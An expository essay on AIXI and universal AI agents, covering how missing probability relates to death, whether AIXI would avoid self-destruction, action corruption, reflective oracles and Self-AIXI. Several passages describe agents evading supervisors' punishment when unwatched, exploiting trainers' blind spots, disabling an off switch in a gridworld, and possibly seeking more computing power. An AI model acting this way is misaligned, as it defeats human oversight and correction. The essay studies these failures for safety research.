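In most of reinforcement learning, a designer can add a constant to every reward without changing which policy is best. Leike and Hutter note that this holds if the environment is a proper probability measure. It can fail for a semimeasure, because the constant is added only at steps the agent lives to see. A designer can fix this by modelling death explicitly as a percept with its own reward and shifting that reward along with the others. In the example, about 47 per cent of the discount weight falls on steps the risk-taking agent survives to see, and about 53 per cent on steps after its death. If each step after death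 has a reward of −1, the risky action is worth −0.237 − 0.526 = −0.763, so the agent returns to the safe action, which is worth −0.6.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the dependence on the reward scale as a safety "tripwire", a mechanism that stops a system when it becomes dangerous. An agent with only negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it could, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The proposal also requires the agent to expect that wrecking its computer will end its percepts, and the theorems don't show that it would expect this.

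### Whose end does a silent program describe?

In a comment under his dialogue, Rob Bensinger doubted that halting programs describe death. He wrote that such a program doesn't specify what a world without AIXI would look like, and is closer to a prediction of "how Everything (including AIXI) could come to an end". Cyan replied that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can model a whole universe, including times when the agent no longer exists.

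Bensinger's description fits a program that halts, and its simulation of the laboratory stops with it. But semimeasure loss also comes from programs that run forever without printing anything more. The program that simulates physics and reads AIXI's input wire could keep simulating the laboratory after the wire goes dead. It would then model a world without AIXI and produce the same loss as a program that halts. So Cyan is right that the class contains such hypotheses.

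AIXI's choices don't depend on which of the two programs is true, since both are worth 0 from the anvil onwards. Bensinger's objection has force here. He wanted an AI that serves as a tool for improving the rest of the world, and such an AI may have to weigh what happens after it is gone. For example, a machine might be able to save a dam only by destroying itself. A reward maximiser assigns the same value to the dam standing as to the dam breaking if its own percepts end either way. This limitation comes from what AIXI values, so adding more hypotheses about death wouldn't remove it.

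Silence also corresponds to death less closely than the definition suggests. A program may fall silent for reasons unrelated to any danger, such as starting an endless calculation. AIXI may also expect its computer to be destroyed without expecting silence, if its leading hypothesis is that a black image and some fixed reward will arrive forever. The value of destruction then depends on that reward. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and AIXI expects a dead wire to register as −1, it will avoid destruction, and the tripwire will fail.

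### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question the interpretation of semimeasure loss in the paper on death, which Hutter had co-written nine years earlier. They know of no strong argument that this loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose that a program that stops producing output may have stopped making predictions, rather than predicted the agent's death.

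They first make precise the interpretation of semimeasure loss as the probability of death. For every semimeasure of the relevant kind, they construct a probability distribution over finite and infinite histories in which the chance that a history stops at a given point equals the loss at that point. They show that this distribution is unique. The designer must then assign a value to each finite history. One option is to count the rewards received before the end, but the construction allows others, so the designer can choose the value of death deliberately instead of letting the reward scale determine it.

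Without some restriction on these choices, there may be no best policy. Suppose first pressing a button at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, with no penalty for delay. Pressing it one step later is always better, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference.

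On the ignorance reading, the history never ends. The missing probability belongs to some continuation of the history, but the agent does not know which. It therefore uses a credal set, a set of probability distributions containing every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. In the example with three hypotheses, suppose that the environment can give only rewards of 0.2 and 1. If the missing 0.2 of probability all goes to the reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If it all goes to the reward of 0.2, the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Other divisions give values in between.

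To get a single number from this range, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of expectation that works even when probabilities don't add up to 1. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

To compute the Choquet integral, one takes the probability that the utility is at least b, for each level b, and integrates these probabilities over all levels. In the example, the levels up to 0.2 contribute 0.2, because no reward is lower than 0.2 and the utility is certain to reach them. Between 0.2 and 1, only the probability of 0.5 assigned to the higher reward counts, which contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is 0.6, the bottom of the range, because for these semimeasures the Choquet integral equals the lowest expectation in the credal set. An agent that maximises the integral therefore chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility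 is highest.

### What changes in the agent's choices

If 0 is the lowest possible reward, as in the usual range from 0 to 1, the two readings lead to the same behaviour. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 at every step, which is also what the death reading assigns to a dead agent. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value in this case.

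The two differ when the rewards are shifted. Suppose we subtract 1 from every reward in the example of the safe and risky actions, where the lowest possible reward was 0. The worst continuation now gives a reward of −1 at each step, so the Choquet value of the risky action is −0.763, as it was with an explicit death-state, and the agent still refuses it. Adding a constant to every possible reward changes the Choquet value of every policy by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The agent also never becomes suicidal, because an action that is certain to end the stream has the value of the worst possible future and can never be better than the alternatives.

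The Choquet rule is pessimistic about rewards, but it can make an agent more reckless with its survival. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment where one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2 but ends the stream half the time. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the end of the stream is treated as death, with reward 0 from then on, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3, so the agent takes the first. They point out that the Choquet value of the second policy is higher than 2/3, because 0 isn't a possible reward in this environment. The worst possible continuation gives 1 at each step, and filling in the lost steps at that rate adds 2/3. The total is 4/3, so the agent now takes the perilous action every time. If the stream ending really does mean death, the agent has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving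 ten steps.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't have to be handled pessimistically. Solomonoff's older approach ignores the silent programs and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the example with three hypotheses, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375, and the expected reward rises to 0.7. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) calls this the most attractive normalisation, both philosophically and technically, though not the only one. For survival, it is the most dangerous of the three treatments. An agent that rescales assigns no probability to the stream ending, so it values the risky action at its full 0.5 and prefers it to the safe action, which is worth 0.4.

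Yet rescaling can produce better predictions, which suggests that the loss doesn't always measure danger. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, discuss infinite sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The rescaled predictor learns this pattern. Without rescaling, the predictor leaves at least some fixed share of its probability unassigned infinitely often on some of these sequences. If that share were a chance of death, the predictor would keep assigning probability to an end that never comes. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think this happens for some versions of the universal prior and not for others. The sequences can't be computable, because the loss shrinks to zero on computable sequences. The theorems about AIXI assume a computable environment, so the example weakens the general link between loss and death more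 than it weakens the link for AIXI.

The worst-case rule is appealing partly because it makes values easier to calculate. If utilities are never negative and a program can approximate them from below, then a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below, with estimates that never fall. This can fail when a designer assigns arbitrary values to histories that end. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth treats the result as some evidence that pessimism is a natural response to ignorance, and says that its implications need further study. Ease of calculation is weak evidence about what it means when a program stops producing output. A designer who wants AIXI to avoid destruction would do better to make 0 the lowest possible reward, since the death reading and the worst-case rule then agree.

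## Can an agent learn from minor damage that its body matters?

Making 0 the lowest reward deters AIXI from dropping the anvil only if AIXI expects the anvil to bring that reward, and it has to learn this from milder events. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes two kinds of lesson. The first is punishment. A human supervisor with a reward button lowers the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, or raises it as AIXI backs away from the rim of a volcano. In the second, engineers tamper with the hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. For example, they hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. They release AIXI after a long and careful course of these lessons.

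### Punishment near the edge

Rob B replies that some jobs are too dangerous for an agent to learn gradually. A supervisor can keep an AI that is curing cancer away from cliffs by punishing it whenever it goes near one, but an AI that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement ends the training. Punishment also can't teach AIXI not to tamper with its recent memories if the tampering makes it forget what it did. Xia would punish the agent for approaching a dangerous act instead of for carrying it out, and adds that a Solomonoff predictor that has seen eight deadly things should recognise a ninth.

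Rob B then raises three objections. One is that AIXI learns only what its trainers think is deadly. A person presses the reward button, so AIXI has to predict what that person will notice. If a danger is too exotic for any human to recognise, AIXI may correctly predict that it won't be punished, and so have no reason to avoid the danger. Better prediction doesn't solve this problem, because it also makes AIXI better at finding its trainers' blind spots.

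Another objection is that AIXI learns to fear only small, passing losses. If it suspects that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, a brief dip in reward won't stop it from looking. Xia suggests punishments that grow without limit towards the edge, but then tiny probabilities of enormous punishments could dominate every decision. Xia and Rob B settle on a large but bounded punishment, roughly equal to all the reward AIXI could still collect before its horizon. If the agent discounts the future, a supervisor can deliver nearly all of this punishment in a limited time. With a discount factor of 0.99, withholding all reward for 459 steps removes 99 per cent of the discounted reward the agent could have collected from that moment on. An agent that expects this at the cliff's edge has nearly as much reason to stay back as one that expects zero reward forever. But each lesson is slow,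 and Rob B warns that fear of the punishment might dominate everything AIXI does.

The remaining objection is the most damaging, because in it AIXI discovers something true. AIXI notices that hands move towards the button before each punishment, and suspects that without the hands it would not be punished. The first time it is alone near a cliff, it can test this suspicion, which is correct because nobody is there to press the button.

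Rob B's points about blind spots and absent supervisors apply much less to tampering than to punishment, because punishment has to be delivered by a person. A magnet slows the arm even if nobody is watching and the trainers don't understand why. But the losses from harmless tampering are still small and temporary, so AIXI has to infer from them that a worse loss could be permanent.

### Why Hutter and Wyeth disagreed

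According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. After all, people believed in immaterial souls for much of history and mostly got along fine. Hutter expects AIXI to form a self-model through its camera. Wyeth explains in a comment under the dialogue that this model would come from the visible results of AIXI's actions, much as someone writing can see the hand that holds the pen. The model might leave out the component that generates and remembers AIXI's action bits, which is the component an anvil would crush.

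Readers pointed out that the comparison with humans leaves out pain, which people who believed in souls also felt. People who can't feel pain injure themselves badly, sometimes fatally, whatever they believe about the mind. Wyeth agreed that giving AIXI something like pain would be wise, and thought it would be easy. Damage sensors can lower the reward directly, and AIXI will learn to avoid triggering them long before it learns what a body is. That would protect AIXI, but it wouldn't show that AIXI could work out the danger for itself.

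Wyeth therefore asked about a different human discovery, that thinking is physical. Surgeons conclude this when they put electrodes into a brain and see behaviour change. Wyeth asked whether AIXI could reach the same conclusion if engineers interfered with its own brain. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about this for some time, until they found that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

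AIXI is defined to follow the policy with the highest expected reward under the universal mixture, which determines what it does after any history it could itself produce. But a policy's expected reward doesn't depend on what it would do in situations it never reaches, so the definition doesn't determine what AIXI does after a history containing an action it would not have chosen. Normally this makes no difference, but tampering can produce such histories through action corruption, a physical interference that makes the executed action differ from the chosen one. To work out what AIXI would learn from action corruption, one must first complete the definition, and Wyeth compares two ways of doing so.

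### Adopting the action or recomputing it

An adopting AIXI treats every executed action as its own, whoever or whatever caused it, and acts optimally from there. The formula for AIXI gives this version if the executed actions a′ go into it as the past. The weight of an environment ν after t steps is then proportional to

$$2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})$$

An environment assigns probabilities to percepts given actions, but not to the actions themselves, so the oddity of an executed action can't count for or against any hypothesis. Wyeth compares this AIXI to someone who watches a dim friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. That person can learn something about the friend from the bad moves, but nothing about the rules of the game.

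A recomputing AIXI ignores the executed actions. At every step, it goes back to the start and works out from its percepts what it would have chosen. It finds its first choice, then its second choice given the first choice and the first percept, and continues to the present:

$$a^*_t=\pi\big(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}\big)$$

Here π is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that each history leads to exactly one action. The agent uses these recomputed choices a\* instead of a′ when it weighs its hypotheses. If it chose the left button and its camera shows its finger on the right one, its hypotheses about the environment have to explain the mismatch.

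The recalculation multiplies the running time by about t, but Wyeth finds that it doesn't put AIXI's approximations in a harder class of computation. The agent also loses no information by ignoring the executed actions, as long as its percepts include an image of them, such as a view of its own hand.

### A magnet that flips the choice

Suppose an agent has two buttons and knows that the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0. A camera shows which button it presses. When engineers switch on a magnet next to the agent's processor, there is a 0.9 probability that its finger goes to the button it did not choose.

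The agent considers two hypotheses. Under the "harmless" hypothesis, the magnet has no effect, and the finger slips once in a hundred presses. Under the "corrupting" hypothesis, the finger goes to the other button nine times in ten while the magnet is on. The corrupting hypothesis takes about ten more bits to describe, so it starts at odds of roughly 1 to 1,000.

The recomputing agent chooses left and sees its finger press right. The probability of this was 0.9 under the corrupting hypothesis and 0.01 under the harmless one, so the odds shift towards corruption by a factor of 90. After two flips, they are about 8 to 1 in favour of corruption.

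The adopting agent sees the same pictures but updates its beliefs in the opposite direction. It has recorded "right" as its action, and the camera shows "right". If the magnet were corrupting its actions, a "right" should have come out as "left" nine times in ten. Each press therefore makes the corrupting hypothesis about ten times less likely, which leaves the agent further from the truth than if it had learned nothing.

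| Flips so far | Probability of corruption, recomputing agent | Probability of corruption, adopting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

The adopting agent keeps choosing left and earns an average of 0.1 per press while the magnet is on. After two flips, the recomputing agent starts choosing right, so its finger usually lands on the left button and it earns an average of 0.9. That is still less than it earns without the magnet, so it has a reason to keep magnets away from its processor. A magnet that flipped half its choices would be worse than one that flipped nine in ten, because no choice of button could then compensate for the flips.

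### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proved a general version of this result. Let f give the probability of each executed action, given the chosen action and the history. From any environment μ, one can build a second environment μ_f that has the corruption inside it. It takes the chosen action, replaces it according to f, and then responds as μ would to the replacement. Writing π_off for the recomputing version of π, and f∘π_off for that agent with its actions corrupted, the theorem is

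$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}\big(a'_{1:t},\,e_{1:t}\big)\;=\;\mu_f^{\,\pi}\big(a^*_{1:t},\,e_{1:t}\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the corrupted agent receives the percepts e in μ, summed over all the actions it might have executed. The right side is the probability that an ordinary AIXI, with nothing interfering, receives the same percepts in μ_f. Since the percepts include the rewards, the two agents also have the same expected reward. Interference with a recomputing agent is therefore equivalent to a change in how the environment responds to its actions, and AIXI's hypotheses can describe such changes.

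The proof uses the fact that a recomputed choice depends only on the percepts, so a given sequence of percepts fixes one choice at each step. The left side then reduces to μ multiplied by f and summed over the executed actions, which is the definition of μ_f. The proof fails for the adopting agent because its next choice also depends on which actions it has executed.

Wyeth concludes that the recomputing AIXI handles computable action corruption optimally. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the theorem also holds for the recomputing version of any deterministic policy, even a bad one. The agent therefore does only as well under corruption as AIXI does in μ_f. AIXI's class contains μ_f only when f is computable, as it is for a magnet that flips presses or an anvil that stops them. The magnet that erased AIXI's memory of the lamp's colour is harder to fit in, because f would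 have to give the action that AIXI would choose with a gap in its records, which is as hard to compute as AIXI itself.

### Whisky and off switches

Researchers have tested a similar distinction on ordinary learning algorithms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, includes one where an agent on its way to a gold coin can drink whisky. Drinking sets the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold.

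Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation. It updates each estimate using the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action available next. A drunk agent usually won't take the best action, but Q-learning values drinking the whisky as though it would, just as AIXI's formula treats each future action as the best one available.

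In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever modified its actions, even if it tries every action in every situation infinitely often. They also trained Q-learning in a smaller whisky world, where the random moves tended to lead away from the goal. After 100 million steps, it still headed for the whisky. More data did not remove the mistake, so by Bensinger's test it is a bias and not ignorance.

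Two other methods learned to avoid the whisky. One was a version of Sarsa that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually executes next. The other was an evolutionary method that judges whole policies by their total reward.

Langlois and Everitt suggest a remedy for Q-learning that resembles Wyeth's. If the agent records the action it chose before the modification, it treats the drunken stumbling as part of how the world responds to its choices, and will learn to leave the whisky alone. This works only if the modification depends on what the agent chose in that situation, so it fails if, say, a supervisor inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

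In another test world, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless the agent disables its off switch. The two methods that avoided the whisky disabled the switch, but Q-learning, which drank the whisky, did not. An agent that takes account of interference with its actions has reason to avoid interference from a supervisor as well as from a magnet. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds, but only by choosing which interventions the agent treats as part of its environment.

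*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also use the whisky task to test agents built on language models. In the second paper, the instructions call the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and don't mention the random moves, so the agent has to discover the danger from experience.

### From a magnet to an anvil

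Every magnet in the lessons is later removed, so AIXI still has to infer that an anvil's effects would be permanent. Wyeth argues from simplicity that it can. Before giving AIXI powerful actuators, the engineers let it learn about the outside world and tamper with its brain without damaging it. The tampering works through ordinary physics. Once AIXI has a good physical theory of everything else, a program that extends the theory to its own processor is only slightly longer. That program predicts that an anvil would permanently corrupt AIXI's actions, possibly with zero reward forever, so AIXI will strongly prefer to avoid it.

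The rival hypothesis is a patchwork that combines the same physics for the rest of the world with a separate rule for each kind of tampering, and under it the agent always regains control. Suppose each rule takes 15 bits, while extending the physics to the processor takes 100. After three kinds of tampering, the patchwork needs 45 bits and is far more probable. After seven, it needs 105 bits, and the physical hypothesis is 32 times as probable. Using the same magnet a thousand times wouldn't change the comparison, because one rule covers every use. The engineers therefore need to tamper in different ways, such as with magnets, heat, low voltage and loose cables.

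To teach AIXI that its body matters, the tampering must also reach the processor, not just the arm. AIXI might suppose that its choices first take effect at the wires to the motors, in which case crushing the processor would change nothing. Tampering with the arm could not refute this hypothesis, but a magnet at the processor that makes the arm do the opposite of what AIXI chose would be strong evidence against it.

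AIXI doesn't have to be certain that damage would be permanent to avoid it. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99 and assigns a 5 per cent probability to receiving a reward of 1 per step forever if it drops an anvil on its head. If it expects to lose only one step's reward when the experiment fails, it drops the anvil, because its expected discounted average reward is about 0.52 per step. If it also assigns a 5 per cent probability to receiving zero reward forever, that average falls to just under 0.5, and it doesn't drop the anvil.

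The argument depends on the simplicity prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that switching to a different reference machine changes the complexity of a sequence by at most a constant, and so adds at most a constant number of wrong predictions. Those extra errors matter little when forecasting a long sequence, but a single one may kill an agent near an anvil.

The argument also requires the engineers to know which kinds of tampering are harmless before AIXI does, and to keep it away from the harmful kinds until it has learned the difference, much like the mentors that some safer learning agents consult. Rob B's worry about blind spots therefore still applies, in a weaker form. The engineers have to be right about what is safe to try, but they don't have to foresee every danger, because what AIXI learns about physics should generalise to new ones.

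### Could AIXI learn that its choices don't matter?

Paul Christiano, in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, predicted that an approximate AIXI would go too far in explaining itself physically. In his example, the agent runs in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire. It could believe that its choices set the signal on the output wire and physics governs everything else, or that physics governs everything, including the output wire, and its choices have no effect. Both beliefs fit the evidence, but Christiano estimated that the second takes about 10,000 fewer bits to describe.

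The belief that its choices have no effect gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them, since they would all have the same value. Christiano argued that stranger hypotheses would then determine its behaviour, such as one where a particular string of outputs earns a huge reward. The agent would try one such string after another and behave erratically.

Wyeth replied that AIXI's environments receive its actions as input and do not have to predict them. A hypothesis in which AIXI's choices control the wire therefore gets the signal right from the choices alone, while a hypothesis that ignores them has to predict the signal from physics. If physics predicts the signal no better than a coin toss, 20 presses that match AIXI's choices favour the first hypothesis by about a million to one. In the sessions with the magnet, the presses stop matching AIXI's choices, and a recomputing AIXI learns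 that it no longer controls the wire.

This is a good reply for AIXI itself, which no computable physics can simulate. It is weaker for an approximation that runs on a real computer, because a detailed enough physical model could predict that computer's output. Christiano considered whether such an agent might be saved by being unable to run the model fast enough to check it, but he thought that relying on an AI's failure to realise something was fragile.

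Wyeth also argued that hypotheses in which AIXI's choices have no effect cancel out when it compares actions. Christiano had already accepted this but worried about the strange hypotheses left over. A commenter answered that for each hypothesis in which a string of outputs earns a reward, there is an equally simple one in which the same string loses a reward. Christiano had called it "outlandishly unlikely" that they would all cancel, but neither he nor the commenter gave a proof.

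### Approximations and missing evidence

Wyeth's theorem assumes that AIXI computes its choices exactly, which no real machine can do. A machine that gains computing power will find past actions that it would no longer choose. It may treat these as corrupted, as if a magnet had flipped them, and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, which would give it a reason to seek more. Wyeth suspects that this could happen under some methods of approximation but has not been able to prove it, because the approximations may be unstable before they converge.

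A recomputing AIXI also learns that it has a body only from interference that affects its performance. If nobody ever tampers with its processor, its recomputed choices always match its actual ones and teach it nothing about anvils. It may be unable to infer that it has a body merely from seeing that computers exist and that one of them could be running it. Wyeth thinks that it can't do anthropic reasoning at all, meaning reasoning from the fact that one exists as a particular kind of observer, but is unsure whether this would matter in practice. The wiki page that Fox created likewise says only that the redefinition "may patch the anvil problem in practice". Agents that predict their own actions, which Wyeth and Hutter review, depart further from AIXI's original design.

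## Can AIXI be rebuilt so that it models itself?

A recomputing AIXI learns about its processor only when something interferes with it. An agent that predicted its own actions could also learn from ordinary operation, because each action would be evidence about what produced it. Researchers have rebuilt AIXI in several ways so that it predicts its own actions or can at least be part of a world. These changes affect which endings the agent can expect and whether its plans allow for its own breakdown.

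### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct change, which they call joint AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and predict only the percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the whole history, as though one program were printing both actions and percepts. The universal distribution ξ_U is the weighted sum of all these hypotheses. To predict the percept e after a history h and an action a, joint AIXI divides one probability by another:

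$$\xi^U(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi_U(hae)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

It then plans as AIXI does, taking the maximum over its actions at every future step.

The division makes the agent's own action count as evidence, since hypotheses that gave the action a higher probability gain weight over those that gave it a lower one. This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, whereas in causal decision theory it considers only what the action would cause.

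Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to a rich universe, where the reward is 0.5 at every step, and 0.1 to a barren one, where the reward is always 0. Going outdoors doesn't affect the reward in either universe, but the agent goes outdoors 1% of the time in the rich universe and 50% of the time in the barren one. If it goes outdoors, the probability of the rich universe drops to about 0.15, and its expected reward per step drops from 0.45 to about 0.08. Joint AIXI would therefore stay indoors, while AIXI would be indifferent.

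Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make an agent follow any deterministic policy. The agent never deviates, because it would take deviating as evidence that it is in a worse universe, so it never finds out that the belief is wrong. Depending on the policy, such a belief might keep a robot away from a cliff or from its charger.

### The world that copies the agent

Wyeth and Hutter consider joint AIXI in a very simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. Given those actions, the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

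AIXI can't fail in this way because, unlike Joint AIXI, it has a limit on how often it can give the correct reward a low probability. If the copying world takes 10 bits to describe, AIXI's mixture always gives the true sequence of rewards a probability of at least 1/1024. The mixture can therefore give the correct reward a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times, whatever actions the agent takes.

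The proof uses the earlier result about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. The actions must form an uncomputable sequence chosen to exploit the predictor's weaknesses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its own hypothesis class, so it is hard to guarantee anything about them.

But joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose such a sequence. In the copying world, an agent that settled on choosing 1 forever would produce a computable history, which the universal distribution learns. To continue failing, the agent would have to keep switching between 0 and 1 in an uncomputable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

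Normalising the distribution (rescaling it as Solomonoff did) removes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI then learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops sending percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

Rescaling is enough to fix Joint AIXI's predictions, so we can infer that it was assigning some probability to receiving no reward at all, rather than expecting the wrong reward. If missing probability stood for death, Joint AIXI would be predicting a risk of death that didn't exist.

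Rescaling removes this false alarm, but it also prevents the agent from treating an end to its percepts as a possible death. The theorem doesn't cover real endings either, since it applies only to worlds whose percepts continue forever. A designer who rescaled would have to represent death as an explicit percept.

Wyeth and Hutter also define a mixture that avoids the copying failure without rescaling. It uses joint hypotheses, but only percepts change their weights. It assigns any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture assigns, so it too can make only a limited number of large errors in the copying world.

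### Putting the agent inside its own class

Joint AIXI still has the computability gap. Its hypotheses are all ordinary programs, and Meulemans and colleagues think joint AIXI itself is probably harder to compute than any of them. It may therefore have no hypothesis that exactly matches a history in which it chooses the actions.

One way to close the gap is to give both the agent and its hypotheses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The best-known oracle determines whether a given program will ever halt. Adding that oracle would not help, because it can't determine whether machines that use it will halt. A stronger oracle could, but it would have the same problem with machines that use the stronger oracle.

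A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Given a machine and a number p, it reports whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p. This seems to invite a paradox, which Meulemans and colleagues illustrate with a "liar" machine. The liar asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the liar always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the liar always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong.

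The contradiction disappears if the oracle can answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. It answers the liar by tossing a fair coin, so the liar outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is an error. The oracle may likewise pick either of two actions that have exactly the same value. Such ties account for much of the difficulty of computing AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter recount that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used reflective oracles in 2015 to build reflective AIXI. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a machine with the oracle can produce. Reflective AIXI can run on such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain another reflective AIXI. If its true environment contains one, its predictions still converge to the truth.

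This removes a barrier that Rob B relied on when he argued that two copies of AIXI could never fully understand each other. It also makes partial damage easier to represent. AIXI could not exactly represent a machine that had lost its memory of the lamp's colour but still computed AIXI otherwise. A machine with a reflective oracle can delete one entry from a history and run the agent's policy on the rest, so the class includes an agent with a gap in its records.

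Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate than AIXI in one respect, because some reflective oracles are limit computable and AIXI is not. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

For survival, reflective AIXI has another drawback. If a machine never produces an answer, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs anyway. For a machine M with history h, the oracle settles on some probability q of outputting 1 that satisfies

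$$\lambda_M(1\mid h)\;\le\; q\;\le\; 1-\lambda_M(0\mid h)$$

where λ_M gives the probabilities with which M actually produces each output. Nothing else restricts q. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, the oracle could divide the missing 0.2 between the two rewards in any way.

Meulemans and colleagues note that the agent can still learn worlds that never stop producing percepts despite this. But, as with rescaling, an end to percepts can no longer represent death. A reflective AIXI can still expect endless zeros after the anvil falls, because its model class still includes a machine that prints zeros forever.

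### Planning with a prediction of oneself

Reflective AIXI can represent a damaged copy of itself, yet it still plans as though it will always make the best choice later on. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replace that assumption with a prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ξ over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture ζ over policies that it might be running. It updates ζ by Bayes' rule from its own actions. Its rule for choosing an action is

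$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here Q is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI therefore optimises only one step.

In the box with two buttons and two presses left, the green lamp has raised the probability of world B to 0.57. If Self-AIXI expects its second press to be random, starting with the right button has an expected total reward of 0.57 + 0.5 = 1.07. If it has learned from earlier boxes that it switches after a zero, the same first press is worth 1.57, as it is for AIXI. Each improved choice enters the history, the self-model learns to predict it, and the agent uses that prediction to evaluate its next choice. An agent that looks one step ahead can therefore come to act as if it looked much further.

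This changes how the agent values damage to itself. AIXI accepted a reward of 0.1 for letting a magnet erase its record of the lamp, because it assumed that it would still press right. Suppose Self-AIXI has accepted such deals before, and its history shows that it pressed left each time. It now expects to press left again, so it refuses. It refuses because it expects to choose badly, which is similar to why Sarsa avoided the whisky. The AIXI that refused did so because it expected its hand to stop obeying.

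Catt and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that Self-AIXI chooses every action by applying its rule to the full history. The agent also needs earlier erasures to learn from, and it can't learn about being destroyed by an anvil this way because it wouldn't survive the first one.

Catt and colleagues prove that, in expectation, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under certain conditions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy must be among the policies it considers. They did not show how to guarantee this for a universal agent, but Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can guarantee it. Another is that the agent must be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that taking an unusual action must not lead to situations where its predicted behaviour falls much further short of the best possible than it usually does.

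Meulemans and colleagues disproved a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic classes of environments. For any fixed number of planning steps, they found a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to the best response. A short-sighted planner that expects to waste an opportunity may never take it, and so never learn that it would have used it well. The agent avoids this problem if it plans further and further ahead over time.

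In practice, the short horizon may not hurt performance much. Catt and colleagues compared approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five small environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### Universes that include the agent

Self-AIXI has a self-model, but it cannot use what it learns about itself to learn about the world, because its prior treats its policy and its environment as independent. Meulemans and colleagues regard this independence as a basic fault in both AIXI and Self-AIXI. They also prove that a self-model does not fix this fault in an agent that plans without limit. If such an agent starts with independent beliefs about its policy and its environment, it behaves exactly like one with no self-model.

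An alternative, embedded universal predictive intelligence, gives the agent a prior over universes, each a single program that produces both actions and percepts. Within that program, the agent and its surroundings can share code. If an agent and a similar machine in its surroundings each take 1,000 bits to describe, two separate descriptions need 2,000 bits. A universe that describes the common design once and then lists the differences might need only 1,050. The simplicity prior gives much more weight to the shorter description, so what the agent learns about the other machine also changes its beliefs about itself.

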